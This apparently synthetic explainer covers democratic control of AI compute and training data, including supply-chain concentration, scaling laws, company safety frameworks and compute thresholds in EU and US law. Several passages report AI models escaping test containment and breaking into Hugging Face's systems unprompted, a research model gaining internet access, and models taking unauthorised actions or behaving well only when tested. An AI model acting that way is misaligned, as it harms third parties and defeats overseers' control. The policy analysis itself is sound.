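# Democratic control of computing power and training data as a means of overseeing AI development

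## What computing power and training data are, and who holds them

Democratic control of computing power and training data is a proposed way to oversee the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Advanced AI systems need very large amounts of both, and a few private firms hold most of the computing power and much of the data. Supporters of the proposal argue that this lets those firms decide how much risk everyone else must bear. They want the public, or bodies answerable to it, to share in that decision by controlling the same inputs. Governments already intervene in narrower ways, by building national computing centres, paying for researchers' computer time and restricting chip exports. How much further a public authority could go depends partly on what these inputs are, how developers use them, and who supplies and holds them.

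### How developers make a model

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To set these numbers, a developer gathers data, mostly text, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program then predicts each token from the ones before it, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over all the data is called the training run. A single chip would take far too long, so developers use a cluster, which is many AI chips networked to work on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described clusters of tens of thousands of chips, and the largest have grown a good deal since.

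After its initial training run, a model is good at continuing text but not much use as a product. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Kasy (2026) attributes this to the propaganda and abuse on the internet, which a model that has learned to imitate the internet will also produce. Developers therefore add post-training. In one form, human workers rate sample answers, and further training pushes the model towards answers like those they rated highly. In another, developers train the model on mathematics and coding problems with well-defined solutions, which improves its skills more than its behaviour.

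Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but popular models produce enormous numbers of answers. Sastry and colleagues cited older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that put inference at 80% to 90% of their AI workloads. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, divide their compute differently. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that covers only the training run behind a released model would therefore miss most of such a developer's computing.

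### How to measure compute

Compute means the computing power used to build or run AI. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the work in a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP per second completes about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in one day (86,400 seconds), and a machine half as fast takes two days to reach the same total. The distinction matters in law because rules may set a total for training runs and a rate for clusters.

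Analysts often measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that AI firms used widely in 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. This conversion uses the chips' rated speeds, and real performance varies with the task. The counts are also rough. In most of the database's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

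Developers want so much compute because more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers have fitted "scaling laws", curves along which a model's prediction error falls as compute and data grow, though each further improvement takes more compute and data than the last. Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010 and grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more on buying or renting chips. That spending is a large part of why universities stopped competing with them.

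### From chip design to cloud rental

The supply of compute starts with chip design, where Nvidia leads and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Most designers have no factory for these chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For leading AI chips, the foundry is almost always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It prints the circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Other firms supply high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and sends it data fast enough to keep it from idling. The finished chips go into data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. The owners use the chips for their own AI work or rent them out over the internet as compute providers, usually called cloud companies.

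No single measure covers every stage. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, counts AI chips weighted by their speed. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers contract manufacturing of all kinds of chips, so its figure understates TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) reports high-bandwidth memory separately. Epoch AI measures ownership by tracking who has bought the chips. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group's rental figures, which include cloud services unrelated to AI.

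| Stage | Largest holders | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 60% | World AI compute, end of 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Position in 2024 (Sastry and colleagues) |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Contract chipmaking of all kinds, second quarter of 2026 (TrendForce) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (rounded) | Second quarter of 2026 (Counterpoint Research) |
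| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | World AI compute, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Cloud rental | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | All cloud infrastructure spending, third quarter of 2026 (Haranas) |

Ownership is becoming more concentrated. The same five firms held a smaller share, 63%, at the start of 2024. Chip design may be becoming less concentrated, as the big cloud companies develop their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives a projection that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. But TSMC makes those chips too, so more competition in design doesn't ease the bottleneck in fabrication.

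Location limits which authorities could use these bottlenecks. Nvidia and the five big owners are American, ASML is Dutch, and TSMC does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. A parliament elsewhere can regulate AI services sold to its citizens, but it has little direct control over how companies make the chips or where most of them run.

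The companies that build AI models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta use chips owned by their parent companies and compete for them with advertising, social media feeds and, at Google, outside customers. Epoch AI's central estimates of developers' compute in December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. Developers can also rent from rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that Musk's company had built for its own models.

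The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five estimates above add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the 16 million in operation if chips take one quarter to go from sale to service, or about half of the 12 million in operation if they take two. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. The leading developers' share is probably rising, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If two firms that began with a fifth of the total kept growing at OpenAI's rate while the world's compute kept tripling each year, they would double their share in about two and a half years.

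### Where training data comes from

Most of the data in a training run is public web text. Kasy describes the training material of large language models as essentially the entire internet, including transcripts of YouTube videos. Nobody holds this material exclusively, and any developer with enough storage and engineers can collect most of it. But the owners of licensed archives, such as newspapers and academic publishers, can sell access by contract or refuse it.

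User data records what people do when they use a product, including their questions, clicks and corrections. A firm with a popular service collects this data as a by-product, and competitors usually cannot buy the same data. Kasy gives the example of Tesla, one of the companies that together have collected billions of hours of driving footage.

Paid workers create human-labelled data by writing example answers, rating outputs or flagging violent and abusive text. Much of this work goes to people on low wages in countries such as Kenya and Venezuela. Sastry and colleagues cited an estimate of $5 billion for the data-labelling market in 2023. Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. Stanford HAI reports that it is still not replacing real data in the main training run. If it could, developers would no longer have to depend on other people's data, since synthetic data costs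 little and has no obvious limit.

It is debatable how much a shortage of data constrains developers. Kasy thinks it is the most fundamental limit, because little other language remains to collect once a developer has used the web, books and video transcripts. Stanford HAI, however, points to gains from choosing data better. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly released model, matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, after its developers pruned the data and removed duplicates. But on one mathematics test, an OLMo 3 model scored 78.1%, while the other models in the comparison all scored above 91%. It seems that careful selection helps developers get much more from limited data, but that the supply still matters.

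No equivalent of the market-share table above exists for training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the datasets behind several of their largest models. Outsiders can estimate training compute without the developer's help, but they have far less evidence about the datasets.

### Compute as a point of intervention

In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues set out a detailed case for overseeing AI through its hardware. They credited T. Hwang as among the first to highlight the importance of compute, in 2018, and the United States had already been restricting exports of AI chips to China since 2022. The paper's nineteen authors came from universities, research institutes and industry, and five of them listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the paper, acknowledged in a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance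 of AI*, that this would raise suspicions of bias towards AI developers, and they called such suspicion healthy.

The 2024 paper bases its case on four properties of compute. Compute is detectable, because frontier training needs large buildings and a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws about 25 megawatts before cooling. OpenAI's data centres had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 75 times as much. Compute is also excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one developer's work is unavailable for another's. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, so an authority has only a handful of firms to deal with.

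These properties are weaker in practice than the list suggests. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Chips are easy to count only with access to the building or the accounts. Working from outside, Epoch AI could only estimate that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Compute is also a poor guide to the danger of small specialised models. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which surpassed human performance at predicting the shapes of proteins with less than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed.

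Sastry and colleagues proposed three ways for governments to use compute: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means learning who is developing advanced AI, and on what scale, from reports by developers and cloud companies or from a register of chips. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, for instance by subsidising universities or safety research, or changing the overall pace of development. Enforcement means using compute to make developers follow rules, for instance by having chips withheld from a developer that breaks the law, or by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run before it starts.

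The paper is much less definite about who should do this. Its "policymakers" include governments, standard-setting bodies and decision-makers at AI companies, and it says only that the authorities should be "ideally legitimate". A ministry, an elected assembly or a cartel of developers could use the four properties equally well, so democratic control needs a separate argument.

The paper rates compute high on all four tests, but rates data medium for excludability and quantifiability and low for detectability and concentration of supply. Much of the difference arises because data can be copied at almost no cost, which makes it hard to withhold once it has been published.

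## The argument that firms set acceptable risk because they hold the inputs

That separate argument begins with the people who bear the risk. Acceptable risk means the level of possible harm that whoever decides is willing to let others bear, and supporters of democratic control object to private companies deciding it. Their case draws on several writers. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. AI development exposes people to risks that they have not consented to.
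2. Developers cannot bring those risks down to zero, so someone has to settle how much risk to tolerate.
3. At present, the companies developing AI settle it.
4. They can do so because they hold scarce inputs, above all compute and data.
5. Decisions that put people at risk should answer to those people.
6. The public should therefore control the inputs.

The list mixes claims about how AI development works with a moral claim about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. The conclusion also goes further than the steps before it. Someone could agree that the public should decide, but want it to act through lawsuits or product safety rules and let firms keep control of the chips and data.

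### How companies set the level now

Large developers use documents called safety frameworks to set out the risks they will tolerate. In a typical framework, the company names dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, sets a threshold for each, and promises certain safeguards for any model that crosses one.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An internal group recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses much lower figures, counting a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more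 than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI covers the risks defined by California and the European Union in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The Californian law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them set the thresholds.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has several times changed the limits in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a "voluntary framework". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy listed the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and committed the company to pausing if it could not provide them. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped the pledge to pause, partly because an executive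 saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had issued four more versions by July 8. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Each change may have had good reasons, but the limits applied only to Anthropic, and it could change them without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

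Companies also apply the thresholds that they write. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as a "High" cybersecurity risk, the lower of its framework's two levels. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this incident did not reach the upper level, "Critical", the company needed to explain how the threshold worked. The wording seems to have allowed a reading in which only a deeper kind of break-in would count, and OpenAI could choose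 whether to read it that way.

OpenAI then chose its own response. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. (Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model tries tasks and the training program rewards success.) The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of safe behaviour. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a new model, Astra, as Critical and set out the safeguards for its release.

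A second pause followed within the month. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited internet access. It has since resumed both. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These precautions are substantial, but OpenAI decided when to stop, what had to change and when the changes were good enough to start again.

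Anthropic has made similar decisions. It paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April the company had kept its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) accepts that this may have been the responsible course but objects that one private firm made such an important decision alone.

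Outsiders have some part in judging risk. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. In November, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI let four outside research groups work inside the company to assess its models and monitoring. These groups can find and publish faults, which makes it harder for OpenAI to misjudge a risk without anyone noticing, but they cannot stop a training run.

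Competition is a bigger qualification, because a company that holds back alone may lose ground to rivals that tolerate more risk. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge. OpenAI made the same point on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it said its autumn pause had hurt its competitive position and proposed safety thresholds for all developers. Companies therefore only partly set the level of acceptable risk, since each chooses under pressure from the others and may accept more risk than it would without that pressure. If anything, this strengthens the case for a public authority, which could hold every developer to the same limit.

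### Why the inputs matter: Kasy's version

To explain the companies' power, Maximilian Kasy defines AI as the construction of systems that maximise a measurable objective. A social media company's program might choose posts to maximise the time users spend on the site, and an employer's program might screen out applicants who are likely to join a union. For a language model, the objective combines predicting the next word with giving answers that human raters like. The owner's values shape this objective most directly through the ratings, because the owner writes the raters' instructions.

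Kasy thinks the important question about AI is who picks a system's objective, because people want different things and automated decisions produce winners and losers. The union filter, for example, may work exactly as the employer intended, and that is what the rejected applicants object to. Much criticism of AI concerns systems that fail at their objective, such as a chatbot that gives unhelpful answers, and Kasy thinks this misses most of the real disputes. He argues that whoever controls data, compute, expertise and energy, which he calls the "means of prediction", picks the objective.

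A few companies control so much of these inputs partly because AI works better at larger scale. Kasy explains this through two kinds of prediction error. Underfitting occurs when a model is too simple to capture the real patterns in its data. Adding parameters helps, but a bigger model needs more compute. Overfitting occurs when a model is too flexible for the amount of data it has seen and fits chance patterns as well as real ones. More data reduces this error. Scaling laws quantify these effects. In an early set that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a model's size, data and compute affected its performance much more than the details of its design.

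In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted a formula to results of this kind:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict language perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

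The table starts with a model they trained, then increases both parameters and data tenfold in each of two steps. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each step needs a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss | Loss above the minimum E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.937 | 0.247 |
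| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.814 | 0.124 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.752 | 0.062 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.123 and the second by only 0.061. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3% and then to 17.3%, and could never pass about 18.5%. Extra compute is also not enough without extra data, because even a model of unlimited size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.853, worse than that of the model in the second row.

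Returns diminish predictably, so a company with enough money can plan around them. Kasy thinks the industry learned from these curves that clever algorithms alone would not be enough to win, and that winning would require buying compute and data on a huge scale. OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026, by the figure he cites, and had spent much of it on compute.

The formula supports his account of why companies spend so much. It is weaker evidence that only the biggest spender can succeed, because at the bottom of the table, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have a loss only 0.06 higher. Whether that difference matters depends on how much a model improves at real work as its loss falls, which the formula does not measure. The formula also leaves out post-training, where developers now do much of their work on skills and behaviour.

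The argument also depends on what "holding" an input means. It works better if this means being able to decide what the input is used for, whether through ownership or a contract. If owning chips gave a company the power to set acceptable risk, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would be setting it for customers like OpenAI and Anthropic, yet OpenAI decided on its own pauses. Cloud companies still matter under the broader definition, because one that can end a contract has power over its customer even if it seldom uses that power. A public authority might prefer to work through cloud companies for the same reason.

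OpenAI's new monitoring is a fairly direct example of how a decision about compute can be a decision about risk. Automated systems monitor what its models do during training and tests, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company did not monitor all of this work. Chips used for monitoring are unavailable for training or for paying customers, so whoever allocates the compute also decides how much of it goes to safety.

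### Catastrophic risk and consent

Other supporters of democratic control worry more about AI escaping human control than about employers' filters. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few if any of the eight billion people who would share the risk from a dangerous model.

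Häggström does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street carries some, but it is hard to say how much is acceptable. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, which is high for a single product. Häggström gives that figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at between 10% and 25% in a 2023 interview that Häggström cites, but nobody has a reliable way to check such estimates.

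Even if everyone agreed on an acceptable level of risk, it would be hard to apply one company at a time. Suppose each new model carried a separate 2% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98^n, which falls below one half at the 35th. To keep the total risk over those 35 releases at 2%, each model could carry only about a 0.06% risk. When several companies each release several models a year, a developer can't tell whether its own risk is tolerable without knowing what the others are doing. This is another reason for someone other than the individual developer to set the limit.

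Informed consent is hard to organise for everyone on Earth. In medicine, it means that each patient can refuse. If each person could refuse a technology, one objector could stop it, and most large engineering projects would never start. Without that veto, some people face risks they have not agreed to. Häggström therefore asks for collective rather than individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it.

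That answers part of the complaint. People who lose the vote would still bear a risk they had rejected, as they do now, but they would have had a say and could try to change the policy at the next election. That second chance would help little against extinction, because no later vote could undo it. A majority that took the argument seriously would presumably accept much less risk of irreversible harm than of harm that society can repair.

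Kasy argues that AI develops as it does because particular people choose that course, and that the conflicts over it are between people. He thinks the debate is usually framed wrongly, because those who expect AI to wipe out humanity and those who expect it to solve every problem both treat its arrival as inevitable and see the main conflict as one between humans and machines. Like Kasy, though, Häggström objects to who makes the decisions now. He blames human choices, mostly those of company leaders, and wants the public to have a say in them.

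Kasy and Häggström differ over what goes wrong, and this affects what control would have to achieve. In Kasy's typical case, the system does what its owner wants at someone else's expense. In Häggström's, it does something its owner didn't want either. The break-in at Hugging Face looks more like Häggström's case, because OpenAI had not instructed its models to attack the company. It still stemmed from OpenAI's decision to test hacking skills with reduced safeguards, but a vote on the models' objective would not obviously have prevented it. In a related criticism, Tao (2026) argues in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* that Kasy's 2025 book, *The Means of Prediction*, focuses on predictive systems and so leaves open what happens with AI that generates content or acts for itself. For those systems, the public would need a say over the conditions of training and testing as well as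 over the objective.

### Whether customers already provide a check

In most industries, companies decide what to make and customers decide whether to buy it. The public doesn't vote on how a kettle manufacturer uses its steel. The objection is that people who dislike what an AI company does can likewise buy elsewhere, and a company that loses enough customers will have to change.

Customer choice can restrain firms when the buyer bears the consequences. Hugging Face suffered a break-in because of a test inside another company, and no purchase that it made or declined would have protected it. Job applicants are subject to screening software, but the employer is the customer and may be happy with it. Kasy adds that some customers can't easily leave. A social network is useful because other people are on it, and its owner can block connections to rival networks, even though customers of competing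 phone companies can easily call each other. Individuals also can't protect themselves by withholding their data, because a model can learn the same patterns from everyone else's.

Kasy also answers with a historical comparison, the enclosure of the commons, in which English landowners turned land that villagers had used together into private property. Farms became more productive, but many smallholders lost their livelihood. Kasy sees AI companies doing something similar with writing, pictures and personal information that people put online for other purposes. An illustrator whose pictures helped train a model that now replaces her has lost something, even though the originals, unlike the fenced fields, are still available to everyone. There was no sale, so she could not have refused it as a customer.

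The enclosure comparison is stronger for data than for compute. AI companies bought or rented their chips from willing sellers, so they did not fence off a commons of processors. For compute, the reply to the market objection has to rest on harm to outsiders. That reply is strong, but it also applies to chemical plants and airlines, which governments oversee by regulating emissions and inspecting aircraft. Governments have rarely thought it necessary to control the supply of steel or aluminium as well.

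### Whether the public knows enough

A second objection is that AI is too technical for voters. Kasy replies that although the mathematics is complicated, the objective is simple. People can discuss whether a university's admissions program should favour high test scores or social mobility without knowing how the program computes its predictions. According to Geyiktepe's report on a Harvard discussion of Kasy's book, the economist Dani Rodrik agreed and suspected that opponents of regulation exaggerate the difficulty. Kasy also wants citizens to have time to learn and deliberate, for example on panels chosen by lot.

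This is persuasive for admissions and hiring but less so for frontier models, where the disagreement is often about facts. Tao thinks Kasy may understate the importance of explainability, people's ability to find out why a complex system produced a particular result. If even the developer can't tell why a model attacked another company's systems, a citizen who knows the model's official objective doesn't know enough to judge the danger.

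AI companies now both measure how dangerous a model is, which takes specialists, and decide how much danger to accept. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from its models' known misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) is "low". Its researchers are better placed than most people to estimate that harm, but they have no special authority on whether the rest of the world should accept it. Voters already decide how much risk to accept from nuclear power, usually through representatives who take expert advice.

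The measurements would have to be good enough to pass on to the public, and Häggström doubts that they are. Testers can't try every situation that will arise after a model's release. A capable model may behave well only because it detects a test, and testing also exposes the staff to the model. If he is right, company leaders are also guessing about the risk. Their technical knowledge then gives them less of a claim to decide alone, but handing the decision to voters wouldn't make the guess better. The uncertainty would be a reason to demand wider safety margins from whoever decides.

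### Why the public should act through inputs

The largest gap in the argument is the step from saying that the public should decide to saying that it should control compute and data. Häggström calls for "fierce regulation" in the United States, followed by binding international agreements, but never asks for control of the inputs. Stanger wants proof of identity for users of the most dangerous capabilities, freedom to move personal histories between providers, and small AI systems that local institutions such as libraries would govern. Even Kasy says, in Geyiktepe's account of the Harvard discussion, that legal worries and bad publicity can also push companies towards choices that serve society better.

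Liability is the simplest alternative. If a company must pay for the damage its models do, it has a reason to be careful, and the government needs no register of chips. Courts can apply the rule to a small hiring program as easily as to a frontier model. But a company can't pay more than it has. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, several times the $57.9 billion it had raised by February 2026. A court could go after the company's other assets, but the company would probably be worth much less after causing such a disaster. Liability is also no use against extinction, and in other cases claimants would have to prove which model caused the harm.

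Product rules act earlier, since a government could require a safety test before a company sells a model, much as it does with medicines. But a rule that took effect only at release would have come too late for some of the worst incidents of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and the September pause followed a research model's unplanned access to the internet.

Lawmakers could close that gap by regulating development itself, without taking control of any inputs. They could order every large developer to train without live internet access, as OpenAI now says it does, and fine those that refuse. Of the alternatives, this one is the hardest to rebut, because a government that can tell companies what to do may not need to control the chips as well.

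The best reply is that an order to developers works only if the authority knows who they are and what they are doing, and can make them obey before the harm occurs. Control of compute helps with both, because a large training run needs a great many chips in known buildings, and a developer that loses access to them has to stop even if it rejects the order. A developer that is fined can continue the run while it contests the fine. Control of compute would therefore serve mainly to back up ordinary rules for frontier development. Powers to inspect, set conditions and cut off access may be enough for that purpose, and the argument does not require public ownership.

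Data matters more in Kasy's version because he is concerned with systems that sort and judge individuals, and data about them is usually harder to obtain than computing power. Many such systems need very little compute, so an employer could run the union filter on an ordinary office server, where an authority monitoring large data centres would never notice it. A law against screening out union members would address the practice directly.

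## Deciding which training runs and developers to cover

A public authority must decide which training runs and companies its rules for frontier models cover before it can use compute to enforce them. Developers outside the rules will keep deciding for themselves how much risk other people bear. But if the rules cover too many developers, the authority will spend its time on harmless models and require paperwork from people who endanger nobody. Most laws set the boundary with a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies.

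### How to estimate the compute in a training run

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it has to choose before training anyway:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, P should include only those.

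Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per token. That is almost ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and 4% below the 10^26 threshold in several American laws and bills. If the developer uses 5% more compute for post-training, the total rises to 1.008 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold too.

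A developer can also estimate a training run's total operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time in seconds. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, so a chip running at 40% of its peak does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish the example run in 2.4 million seconds, or about 28 days.

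The 28-day training run would pass the EU's compute threshold within the first three days. The EU's AI Act gives developers up to two weeks to notify the Commission, so a developer that waited until the run passed the threshold could send its notice as late as day 17. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the run's total compute before the main run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold.

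These estimates can be rough. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way, so the true figure in the example could be anywhere between 6.7 × 10^25 and 12.5 × 10^25. That whole range is above the EU threshold, but an American regulator that allowed the same margin could not tell whether the model was above or below 10^26.

Deciding which compute to count takes more judgement than adding it up. The Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including post-training and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose an older model of the same size had written 10 trillion tokens of candidate text for the example run. At two operations per parameter per token, this would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 10.4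 × 10^25, even before post-training. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, but does not mention synthetic data. Two regulators with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

The Commission does not count safety evaluations, failed experiments or research that only teaches staff how to train better towards a model's total training compute. In distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, it also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Much of a small model's ability can therefore come from a huge training run that is not included in its total.

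### The tests in force and under discussion

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission can designate a model below this threshold if it is equally capable or has an equivalent impact.

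*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the American state laws. California's transparency act, SB 53, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started with different criteria, including one for cheap distilled models, but its final version adopted California's.

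The FRONTIER Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies. Developers in every tier must publish reports on their models and report serious incidents. Those in the middle and top tiers must also have safety frameworks and yearly audits, and those in the top tier must undergo continuous outside assessment as well.

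| Test | Compute line | Size of developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10^23 FLOP, plus ability to generate language, images or video | Any | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Any | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53, main duties | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue in a year | In force |
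| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Signed December 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | 10^26 FLOP | Any | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in three years | Bill in committee |

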